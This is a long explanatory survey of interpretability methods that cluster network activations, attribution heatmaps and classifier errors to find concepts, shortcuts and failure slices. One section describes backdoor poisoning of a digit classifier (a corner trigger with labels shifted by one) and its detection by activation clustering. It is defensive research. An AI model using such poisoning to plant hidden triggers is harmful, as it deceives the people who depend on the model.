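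They trained the same design several times from different random starting weights. The runs matched the true subclasses about equally well, but at most layers they grouped the photos quite differently. Agreement was high only in some cases, such as the last few layers of networks trained on the shuffled classes. This is their most troubling result for anyone who wants to name clusters, because a cluster in one network may have no counterpart in another network trained on the same data.

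Activations can also contain information about a property without clustering by it. Nguyen and Kornblith trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the subclass from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The probe's accuracy rose almost steadily from layer to layer, while the quality of the clusters went up and down. So failing to find a cluster for a property is weak evidence that the network has lost it.

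### Automatic Concept-based Explanations

A cluster of whole photos can be hard to name, because its members may share scenery, objects and colours at once. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) cluster pieces of photos instead. They use this method, ACE, to look for the visual concepts behind one class at a time. They applied it to 100 of the 1,000 classes in the image classifier Inception-V3.

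1. For each class, they take 50 photos and cut each one up three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments. The large segments tend to hold whole objects, and the small ones hold parts or textures.
2. They enlarge each segment to the size of a full photo, run it through the classifier and record its activation at a late layer.
3. They cluster the activations with k-means, using K = 25.
4. They keep only the 40 segments nearest to each centre. They also drop clusters that have few members or come from only a few photos, such as a patch of grass that appears in one photo of a police van. Each remaining cluster counts as a concept.
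5. They score how much each concept matters to the class, using an earlier method called TCAV.

TCAV starts with a direction w in activation space that points towards examples of the concept and away from other images. For each photo of the class, it calculates the slope of the class score as the activation moves in that direction:

S = w · ∇s(h)

Here h is the photo's activation, s(h) is the score the rest of the network gives the class, and ∇s(h) lists how steeply that score changes with each number in h. The concept's importance is the share of the class's photos for which S is positive.

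For police vans, the important concepts included the word "police" and the tyres, but not the asphalt. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 basketball photos they checked from the training data, so the classifier could have learned to rely on jerseys.

To test the importance scores, they assigned each segment of 1,000 new photos to the nearest concept. Adding only the five most important concepts restored about 80% of the classifier's original accuracy. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the photos it had classified correctly. They also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier chose the right class more than 80% of the time, while a random guess among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the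 time. The classifier recognized "zebra" from pieces of zebra skin, without the animal's shape.

These are good tests of whether the classifier responds to the segments, but weaker tests of the names people give the concepts, because deleting a jersey also deletes its colour, its folds and part of the player. The editing itself may cause some of the errors.

To test whether the clusters make sense to people, thirty participants saw six segments at a time and had to find the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts labelled by hand. Accuracy was this high partly because of pruning, which keeps at most 1,000 of the roughly 7,250 segments that ACE cuts from 50 photos of each class.

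Participants agreed less about what to call the concepts, so the explanation can be uncertain even when people easily recognise a cluster as coherent. When they described a concept in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". These are different claims about the classifier, because a network that responds to faces might ignore a person seen from behind.

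### Finding poisoned training data

Clusters are easier to check when researchers have planted the cause themselves. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) did this with poisoned training data, which an attacker uses to hide a trigger that makes the network give a wrong answer. In one experiment, they added a small pattern to the corner of some handwritten digits and raised those digits' labels by one, so a marked 6 was labeled 7. The trained network classifies both a marked 6 and an ordinary 7 as 7, but for different reasons, so Chen and colleagues expected the two inputs to produce different activations.

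They took the last hidden layer's activations for all the training examples, grouped them by the class the network predicted, and compressed each example's activations to ten numbers. Then they ran k-means with K = 2 on each class. For comparison, they did the same with the raw pixels of the digits.

| Data | What they clustered | Share poisoned | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Activations | 10% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
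| Handwritten digits | Pixels | 10% | 58.6% | 15.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Pixels | 33% | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Traffic signs | Activations | 15% and 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | Activations | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that the method flags. It is more informative than accuracy here, because a method that flagged nothing would be about 90% accurate when 10% of the data is poisoned. The comparison with pixels shows that the network's processing made the groups much easier to separate.

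With K = 2, however, k-means also splits clean classes, so a user still has to check whether either cluster is poisoned. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and never more unevenly than 70 to 30, while a poisoned class split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. Silhouette scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean classes and from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned ones, so the ranges overlapped slightly.

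Chen and colleagues got the clearest answer by retraining. They removed a suspect cluster, trained a new network without it and had that network classify the removed examples. They then divided the number it assigned their given label by the number it assigned the most common other label. This ratio was at least 3.5 for every clean class they tested and at most 0.13 for every poisoned one. The poisoned ratios were low because the new network recognised most marked 6s as 6s. The researchers also corrected the labels of the poisoned digits and continued training the original network. Its error rates on a mix of clean and poisoned digits fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%, so the clusters had picked out the examples responsible for the backdoor.

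This success fits Nguyen and Kornblith's finding about unrelated subclasses, because a poisoned class mixes inputs that the network has to recognise by different features. Chen and colleagues saw the same contrast when they merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned digits stood apart, but the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from each other, since training didn't require the network to tell them apart. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers can leave poisoned and clean activations poorly separated, which limits the approach.

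### Is the information in a cluster used?

The main objection to reading concepts from clusters is that a network may encode something, such as the grass in the cow example, without using it. McClelland and co-authors trained Elman's type of network on strings of symbols from a small artificial grammar with a fixed set of states. When the network had as few hidden neurons as possible, its activations came to match those states. But a network without this match could still recognise the grammar's strings perfectly. A neat match between clusters and categories therefore does not show that the network's performance depends on it.

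TCAV partly answers the objection, because it measures how the class score responds to a change in the activation. But it tests only a very small change, and it describes each concept by a single direction. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out that one concept may be spread over several clusters. For example, striped animals may form one cluster of tigers and another of zebras, with lions and cows placed so that no straight boundary separates striped from unstriped. ACE may have this problem too, since it returned calm, wavy and shiny sea as three separate concepts.

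Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore draw a curved boundary around a concept's examples and score a class by the share of its activations that fall inside. Across three datasets, these scores correlated at 0.86 to 1.00 with how often people had marked the concept as present in each class, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for TCAV. They conclude that their scores reflect the association between classes and concepts more faithfully. But this comparison favours scores that measure whether a concept is present over scores that measure whether the classifier uses it. If a classifier ignored the grass in a class of cow photos, their score for grass would still be high, while a low TCAV score would correctly indicate that the classifier didn't use it.

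Deletion tests such as ACE's come closer to measuring whether the network uses a concept, because they change the input and record the network's answer. Chen and colleagues' relabelling goes further, since it changes what the network learned and removes the behaviour. But it requires knowing the correct labels, which is rarely possible for a concept such as "jersey".

Kauffmann and colleagues take up a related question, which is what puts an input in a particular cluster. They rewrite k-means as two extra layers on top of the network, without any retraining. For an activation x in cluster c, with centre μ_c, the first of these layers compares c with every other cluster k:

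h_k = ‖x − μ_k‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μ_k) · x + ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

The squared length of x cancels, leaving a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation plus a constant, which is what an ordinary network layer computes. The other layer takes a smoothed minimum of the h_k, so the closest other cluster has the most influence. A positive result means x is nearer to its own cluster's centre than to any other.

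In the example with four photos, the meadow cluster is centred at (6, 1) and the beach cluster at (0, 1). The weights are 2 × (6, 0) = (12, 0) and the constant is 1 − 37 = −36. For the cow in the meadow, h = 12 × 6 + 0 × 2 − 36 = 36. The animal number has zero weight, so the photo's cluster depends only on the grass number.

Once the clustering is part of the network, an attribution method can pass the membership score back through the layers and divide it among the pixels. The heatmap shows which parts of a photo put it in its cluster, which helps people name the cluster. It does not show whether the classifier's answer depends on those parts.

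Kauffmann and colleagues tested their heatmaps on handwritten digits by replacing the highest-scoring pixels first and recording how fast the membership score fell. The score fell faster than with two simple gradient methods, but more slowly than with two methods that need much more computation. Those two had an advantage because they built their heatmaps from the same reference image that supplied the replacement pixels.

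## Clusters of heatmaps and the strategies behind predictions

A cluster of activations can show that a classifier encodes grass, but not that its answers depend on grass. Clustering attribution heatmaps instead of activations should group inputs by what the classifier relied on. Two similar photos of cows would fall into different clusters if the classifier relied on the grass in one and the horns in the other.

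Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, use the term "prediction strategy" for a pattern of reliance that recurs across many inputs. A Clever Hans strategy gives the right answer for an irrelevant reason. The name comes from a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to his examiner's body language. A classifier with such a strategy does well on test photos that contain the same coincidence as the training photos, so the problem doesn't show up in its test score.

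In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) distinguish these accidental shortcuts from planted backdoors. A backdoor trigger overrides everything else in an input, whereas an accidental shortcut usually appears alongside genuine signs of the class, so it has a weaker influence and is harder to detect.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Lapuschkin and colleagues make their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. If neuron i contributes z_ij to neuron j, and neuron j has relevance R_j, then neuron i receives

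R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) R_j

The sum in the denominator runs over all neurons that feed into j. Each neuron therefore passes on exactly the relevance it received, and the pixel scores add up to the output.

Suppose a tiny cow classifier has two inputs, grass with a value of 2 and horns with a value of 1. One hidden neuron receives 4 from the grass and 2 from the horns, so its activation is 6. A second receives 4 from the grass alone, so its activation is 4. The output is the sum of the two activations, 10. Working backwards from the output, we assign the neurons relevances of 6 and 4. The first neuron passes 4 to the grass and 2 to the horns, and the second passes all 4 to the grass. The heatmap therefore shows 8 for the grass and 2 for the horns.

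Negative contributions make it less clear how to divide relevance. If a neuron with relevance 1 received +5 from one input and −4 from another, the formula gives them relevances of 5 and −4. A variant that counts only positive contributions gives 1 and 0, and a variant that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by −1 gives 2 and −1. All three pairs add to 1, so the requirement to conserve relevance doesn't determine which is right. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the positive-only variant for most layers of their game-playing networks and the variant with weights 2 and −1 for their image network.

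### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Their clustering method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), handles one class at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap for every photo of the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a compact representation, a 20 × 20 grid of summed scores. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each heatmap to its k nearest neighbours, where k is the logarithm of the number of heatmaps. Two heatmaps are linked if either is among the other's nearest.
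4. Compute the graph's Laplacian, L = D − W. The matrix W has a 1 for every linked pair and zeros elsewhere, and D lists each heatmap's number of links along its diagonal.
5. Find the eigenvectors of L and use them to cluster the heatmaps.

An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per heatmap, that L scales by a constant called the eigenvalue. For an eigenvector y of unit length, the eigenvalue equals the sum of (y_i − y_j)² over all linked pairs. It is small when linked heatmaps have similar numbers, and zero when the numbers are the same throughout each connected group. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the user looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called the eigengap. A standard clustering method such as k-means then groups the heatmaps by their numbers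 in the eigenvectors, and a t-SNE map displays the result.

Take six heatmaps, A to F, each shrunk to two scores that add up to 10, one for the ground and one for the animal. A, B and C have ground scores of 9, 8 and 7, and D, E and F have 3, 2 and 1. With k = 2, each heatmap links to the other two in its group, which makes two separate triangles. The block of L for A, B and C is

(2, −1, −1)
(−1, 2, −1)
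(−1, −1, 2)

and the block for D, E and F is the same. The table gives the eigenvalues for this set and for two others.

| Ground scores of A to F | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7, 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| 9, 8, 5.5, 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 |
| 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 |

The first row has two zero eigenvalues, so there are two clusters. In the second row, C lies between the groups, and its link to D joins the triangles, but the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.44 is proportional to (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), so its signs put A, B and C on one side and D, E and F on the other.

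The scores in the third row are evenly spaced, with no groups, yet they produce the same graph and the same eigengap, because the graph records which heatmaps are nearest neighbours but not how far apart they are. The problem looks worse with only six points than it is in practice. Lapuschkin and colleagues generated larger samples from four overlapping bell curves, and the eigengap disappeared once the curves overlapped heavily. They also got similar results on their photos when they used distances instead of simple links. An eigengap still doesn't prove that the network has several strategies for a class, but it is a reason to examine that class more closely.

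### Copyright tags and padded skies

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photos with 20 classes. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of image classifier that summarizes small local patterns in a photo and takes a weighted sum. On horses, the two had almost the same average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks photos of a class above the rest. The network scored 81.6 and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5.

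Researchers had already noticed from individual heatmaps that the Fisher vector classifier focused on a copyright tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photos. This made horses a good test for SpRAy, which found four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two both came from the tag, one in upright photos and one in wide photos, because the tag sits in a different place in each format. The raw photos and the neural network's heatmaps each formed only one main group, so the four clusters reflect how the Fisher vector classifier used the photos and not just what the photos look like.

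To test whether the tag mattered, the researchers edited it out of a horse photo, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse. Across the test photos, the classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of horses when the tag was present, whereas the tag made little difference to the neural network.

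Using SpRAy, the researchers also found a shortcut in the neural network that they had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square inputs, so they had padded each photo by copying the pixels at its edges. For a plane in the sky, this usually added plain blue strips. In one small cluster of aeroplane photos, the relevance lay on the top and bottom borders.

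They then tried other ways of making the photos square. Every alternative gave a lower average aeroplane score than copying the edge pixels, with random noise lowering it most and plain sky blue least. Confusion caused by artificial borders would not alone explain why the blue border, which was equally artificial, did so little harm. The researchers also tested about 4,700 photos without aeroplanes. Borders of a constant colour raised the aeroplane score more when they were at the top and bottom than when they were at the sides. These tests are stronger evidence for SpRAy than the copyright tag, because the clusters led to a new hypothesis that the edited photos then supported. The network still recognised most aeroplanes mainly by the planes themselves.

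### Phases of play in pinball and Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that had learned to play the Atari game Video Pinball without using the flippers. The network moved the ball by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting. It first sent the ball through a passage at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, and then bounced it through a passage at the top left for as long as it could. The researchers discovered this strategy by examining individual heatmaps and watching the network play.

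They then applied SpRAy to about 95 seconds of play. One cluster, about 30% of the recording, showed the network steering the ball towards the top right. Two others, together about half the recording, covered play at the top left, one with the ball high and the other with it low. Clustering the screen images alone produced many more small groups. The heatmaps give the flippers almost no relevance, and the network's play supports this, although hiding the flippers on screen would be a more direct test.

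In Breakout, the clusters separated early play, when the wall was mostly intact, from late play, when the ball was above it. Zahavy and colleagues found similar phases by mapping the activations of a network playing the same game. This agreement only modestly supports both methods, because an open tunnel through the wall changes the game so much that almost any record of play would reflect it.

### Searching many classes and removing a shortcut

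With 20 classes, a person can compare the eigenvalues by eye. Anders and colleagues wanted to search ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so they gave each class a score for how cleanly its heatmaps separate:

τ = (1/|𝕂|) Σ R(C), summed over the clusterings C in 𝕂

Here 𝕂 is a set of different clusterings of the same heatmaps, and |𝕂| is how many there are. R(C) is high when the cluster centres are far apart compared with the spread inside each cluster. The researchers calculate it from the eigenvectors and then inspect the classes with the highest τ. A high score may come from a shortcut or from a harmless difference, such as planes in the air and planes on the ground, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which it is.

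Once they have found a shortcut, they propose two ways to remove it. One adds the artifact to training photos of other classes and continues the training, so that the artifact no longer points to a single class. The other, P-ClArC, leaves the weights alone and inserts a step that changes the activations:

h(x) = x − (v · x)v + (v · z)v

The vector v has length 1 and points in the artifact's direction, which the researchers estimate by comparing photos with and without the artifact. The point z is the average activation of the photos without it. The formula sets every activation's position along v to that of z and leaves all other directions unchanged.

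Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for horse shape and one for the tag, and the classifier labels an image "horse" when their sum exceeds 2. A car with the tag has the activation (0, 5), so the classifier labels it a horse. The average activation of horses without the tag, z, is (3, 0). If v is (0, 1), the car's activation becomes (0, 0), and the classifier no longer labels it a horse.

But suppose the tagged photos also show horses more clearly, so that the researchers estimate v as (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary car at (0, 0) then moves to (1.08, 1.44). These coordinates add up to 2.52, so the classifier now classifies the car as a horse. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that P-ClArC relies on the strong assumption that the network encodes everything else at right angles to v.

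### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained small image classifiers on five tasks, each with a known shortcut.

| Dataset | What the classifier should use | Shortcut | Did SpRAy give usable groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | Yes, in both versions |
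| CelebA Smiling | The mouth | How opaque a watermark is | Symmetric version only |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender | No |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer in tissue | Colour cast that differs by hospital | Asymmetric version only |
| Follicles | Layers of cells around an egg | Size of the follicle | Yes |

For every dataset except Follicles, they made two versions with 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut gives the right answer for 98% of the images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, one value of the shortcut appears in half of one class and only 2% of the other. The rarest group in each version has only ten images, with eight available for training and two for validation (choosing between trained models).

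SpRAy produced usable groups of varying quality in five of the nine cases. In the symmetric version of Squares, it put 11 images in one of the rare groups, and nine of them belonged there. In CelebA Smiling, it put 30 images in the group of unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark, but only six belonged there. This was surprising because SpRAy was originally showcased on a watermark, but here every photo had a watermark and only its opacity varied.

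SpRAy also needed a lot of human judgement. Four standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups from the eigenvectors, although one of them, DBSCAN, occasionally did. Delzer and Bender instead drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps, which can exaggerate or hide clusters. They tried many settings, and the most important was the layer at which they computed the relevance scores. For Squares, a middle layer separated bright backgrounds from dark ones better than a late layer. They already knew which shortcut to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same groups.

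Some failures may partly reflect what the classifiers had learned. On CelebA Blond, SpRAy grouped the photos by background colour instead of gender. The classifier's accuracy on its worst group was about 40%, compared with 1% to 12% for most of the others, so it may have relied less on the planned shortcut and more on the background. This doesn't explain the failures on the asymmetric version of CelebA Smiling and the symmetric version of Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy was 1% and 9% and the classifiers depended heavily on the shortcut. In Camelyon17, a black bar across a few images stood out more than the colour cast and skewed the clustering.

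Delzer and Bender then used the groups to correct the classifiers. The table shows test accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so a classifier that relies entirely on a symmetric shortcut scores about 50%. P-ClArC needs to know which images contain the shortcut, so they ran it once with the true groups and once with the SpRAy groups. In their version, they trained the classifier further after changing the activations.

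| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC, true groups | P-ClArC, SpRAy groups | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | – | 86.6 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | – | 79.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | – | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | – | 78.7 |
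| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 83.9 |

P-ClArC improved every classifier it could be applied to, even with poor groups. The gains are hard to compare precisely because a validation set with two images per rare group does not reliably identify the best model. P-ClArC did better on Follicles with the SpRAy groups than with the true ones, which Delzer and Bender think was due to this unreliable model selection and not to better labels. RR-ClArC, a related method that trains the network to be less sensitive to v, reached 86.8% on symmetric Squares with the SpRAy groups, but only 68.8% on Follicles, below the uncorrected classifier.

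Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) does not require the data to be divided into groups. A generative model alters each photo until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If a darker watermark changes the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" while the mouth stays the same, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling" and the altered photo joins the training data. CFKD performed best on most datasets but did not improve results on asymmetric Camelyon17. The comparison somewhat favours CFKD because only CFKD had help from a second network trained on balanced data, which acted as the teacher in place of a human expert.

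### When the heatmaps are wrong

If a heatmap misrepresents what the network used, the clusters will reflect the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with planted marks suggests that such mistakes are common. Anders and colleagues also cite work showing that someone can alter a network so that its heatmaps show almost anything while its predictions stay the same.

One heatmap method can also show a whole strategy that another doesn't. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that, during training on Breakout, LRP assigned more and more relevance to the tunnel through the bricks, while a gradient method assigned it none. They prefer LRP partly because its heatmaps are clearer and line up better with objects in the game. That makes the heatmaps more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. They also argue that the gradient measures something different, namely how the output would change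 if a pixel changed slightly. Even so, clusters made from the gradient heatmaps might have shown no sign of the tunnel strategy.

Some errors in heatmaps do less damage to the clustering. Delzer and Bender found that sensible-looking heatmaps often clustered badly on the CelebA photos, while poor-looking ones clustered well on Squares. They conclude that heatmaps need to be similar within a group and different between groups more than they need to look right. For example, if a method always moved the relevance of grass onto the cow's feet, photos that the network classified by their grass would still form a cluster, but a person looking at the heatmaps would mislabel it "feet".

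A pixel heatmap shows where the relevant evidence is, but not which property of that spot matters. It also can't isolate a colour cast, which covers the whole image. Delzer and Bender therefore computed relevance scores at deeper layers, where different concepts are more likely to have separate neurons. These scores can separate two reasons for a prediction even when their evidence overlaps in the photo, but a person can no longer read them as a picture.

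The best way to address these doubts is to change the input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag and the padding. These tests record the classifier's predictions, so they do not depend on the heatmaps being right. Without such a test, the evidence can remain ambiguous. For example, the neural network recognised more horses in photos with hurdles, which could mean that it used the hurdles. Its heatmaps instead highlighted the horses, which were jumping towards the camera, but painting out the hurdles would be a more reliable test.

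Changing the input can only test a strategy that someone already suspects. It can show that a cluster is false, but it can't reveal a shortcut that never formed a cluster, such as the hospital colours in the symmetric version of Camelyon17.

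## Clusters of errors and their names in words

A shortcut fails when the coincidence it relies on is missing, so researchers can also look for shortcuts among a network's mistakes. This requires correctly labelled test inputs but not heatmaps, and it can also find failures unrelated to shortcuts. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss patients who don't have a drain yet, which could be life-threatening.

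These patients form a slice, a group of inputs that share a describable property and on which the network does unusually badly. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the slice had to be at least 10 percentage points lower than on the rest of the inputs.

A group can meet one of these conditions without the other. Suppose the cow classifier recognises 855 of 900 cows in meadows and 30 of 100 cows on beaches.

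| Group | Photos | Accuracy | Is it a slice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cows in meadows | 900 | 95% | No, accuracy is high |
| All missed cows | 115 | 0% | No, 45 are in meadows and 70 on beaches |
| All cows on beaches | 100 | 30% | Yes |
| Missed cows in meadows | 45 | 0% | No, it leaves out the 855 that the classifier recognised |

Clustering by appearance alone could return the first group, and sorting by error alone returns the second. The last group is the most misleading, because its photos share a property and the classifier got all of them wrong. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues warn about this case in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022). If a classifier is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people, a method that returns only the other 10% makes it look as if the classifier always fails on photos of zebras with people.

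### How Domino finds and names slices

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, first turns each photo into an embedding with CLIP, a separate model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP also embeds text and places a photo near phrases that describe it.

Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several clusters. Each cluster j has a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, a set of probabilities for the correct labels and another for the classifier's predictions. For photo i, let z_i be the embedding, y_i the correct label and ŷ_i the prediction. Domino looks for the clusters that maximize

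ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) P(z_i | S_j) P(y_i | S_j)^γ P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ

Here P(S_j) is the probability that a photo belongs to cluster j, and the other terms are the probabilities of its embedding, label and prediction within that cluster. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each photo is to belong to each cluster and refitting the clusters.

The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. Suppose clusters A and B are equally large and contain only cows, and the classifier misses 10% of the cows in A and 90% of those in B. One missed cow has an embedding that is 100 times as probable in A as in B. With γ = 0, the odds are 100 to 1 that the photo belongs to A. With γ = 1, they fall to about 11 to 1. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, they are about 35 million to 1 in favour of B. A high γ therefore produces clusters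 of similar errors, but the photos in them may have less in common. The researchers advise lowering γ when the clusters look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does well on them.

Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of correct labels. The two mixes can be identical even when every prediction in a cluster is wrong, for example if half of the photos show cows that the classifier missed and half show sheep that it called cows. To discourage such clusters, Domino starts each cluster with photos that nearly all have the same label and the same prediction.

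To name a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the most common class in it, and picks the phrase t whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result:

name = argmax_t z_t · (z̄_cluster − z̄_class)

Suppose an embedding has one number for "cow" and one for "beach". The cluster's average is (5, 3) and the average for all cows is (5, 0.3). Without subtracting the cow average, "a photo of a cow", with embedding (1, 0), would score 5, and "a photo of a beach", with embedding (0, 1), would score 3. Subtracting it leaves (0, 2.7), so the cow phrase scores 0 and the beach phrase scores 2.7. Domino can only choose from the phrases it is given. For ImageNet, these were "a photo of" combined with each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia.

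Domino was tested on 1,235 classifiers with known slices. Each slice was created by making a subclass rare in the training data, making a property correlate with the label, or giving a subclass many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On everyday photos, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

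A much simpler method, dividing the photos by their correct label and the classifier's prediction, did better on the correlated slices. When a classifier relies heavily on one property, most of its errors come from photos where that property is misleading, so the errors form a fairly coherent group without any clustering. In the cow example, 61% of all missed cows are on beaches.

Domino uses the classifier's predictions but not its activations, so its clusters show where the classifier fails in terms of properties that CLIP encodes. When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced CLIP's embeddings with the classifier's last-layer activations for everyday photos, the share of each cluster's top ten photos that belonged to the true slice fell by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller for correlated slices. They explain that a classifier is likely to encode a property it relies on but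 may have learned little about a rare subclass.

### Tests with planted failures

The 1,235 classifiers may also have had slices that nobody planted, so a reported group that matches no planted slice could be either a mistake or a real failure. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to remove this ambiguity. It generates simple images of shapes and trains a network to tell whether an image contains a square. To plant a slice, it picks a combination of properties, such as a square together with a circle, and mislabels every training image with that combination. The resulting networks were right on about 99% of images outside the planted slices and on almost none inside them.

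The researchers also introduced a method called PlaneSpot. It compresses the classifier's last-layer activations to two numbers with a relative of t-SNE, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and fits a mixture model to all three. They compared PlaneSpot with Domino and two other methods on 100 networks with one to three planted slices each. A reported group counted as correct if at least 80% of its images came from one planted slice. A slice counted as found if the correct groups together covered at least 80% of it. A false discovery is a reported group that matches no planted slice.

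They then repeated the test with real photos, mislabelling groups such as photos of elephants with people, and lowered both thresholds to 50%. The number of false discoveries in this test is unknown, because the networks may have had failures besides those caused by the mislabelling.

| Method | What it groups | Slices found, shapes | False discoveries, shapes | Slices found, photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
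| Barlow | Activations of a separate, robustly trained network | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | The classifier's activations | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP embeddings | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | A two-dimensional map of the classifier's activations | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot's low rate of false discoveries shows that clusters on a two-dimensional map can correspond to real failures, despite the distortions of t-SNE and similar methods. But in photos, even the best method missed about half the slices, although the rules were easier. All the methods did worse when a network had several slices, often because they merged two slices into one group. Most also had more trouble with narrowly defined slices.

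Plumb and colleagues leave open whether failures planted through wrong labels resemble natural ones. Planted failures may be easier to find, because a network trained on wrong labels has to tell the planted images apart from the others to answer differently on them. This is much like the networks with poisoned digits, whose activations split into clear clusters. A network that naturally fails on cows on beaches may never have learned to distinguish those images from others.

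### Grouping errors by the training data behind them

Photos that look alike may be misclassified for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore require the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason", and they look for the reason in the training data. They use influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example z (a measure of how wrong the network is) would change if the network were retrained without a training example z′:

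I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L lists how steeply the loss changes with each of the network's weights, and H is a matrix that describes how those slopes change. Wang and colleagues treat two errors as having the same cause if every training example has a similar influence on both. Comparing errors this way would take one number per training example, so they compress each test example to about 100 numbers, called an influence embedding. The dot product of two influence embeddings approximates the influence of one example on the other. Their method, InfEmbed, runs k-means on these embeddings.

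For the weights of the last layer alone, and leaving out H, two examples are similar when this product is large:

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

Here x is the last hidden layer's activation, p lists the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for the others. If the classifier gives each of two missed cows a 0.3 probability of being a cow, y − p is (0.7, −0.7) for both, and the first factor is 0.98. The first factor is 0.07 for a missed cow and a cow recognised with a probability of 0.95, and −0.98 for a missed cow and a sheep given a 0.7 probability of being a cow. The method therefore tends to separate missed cows, recognised cows and false alarms without needing a setting like γ.

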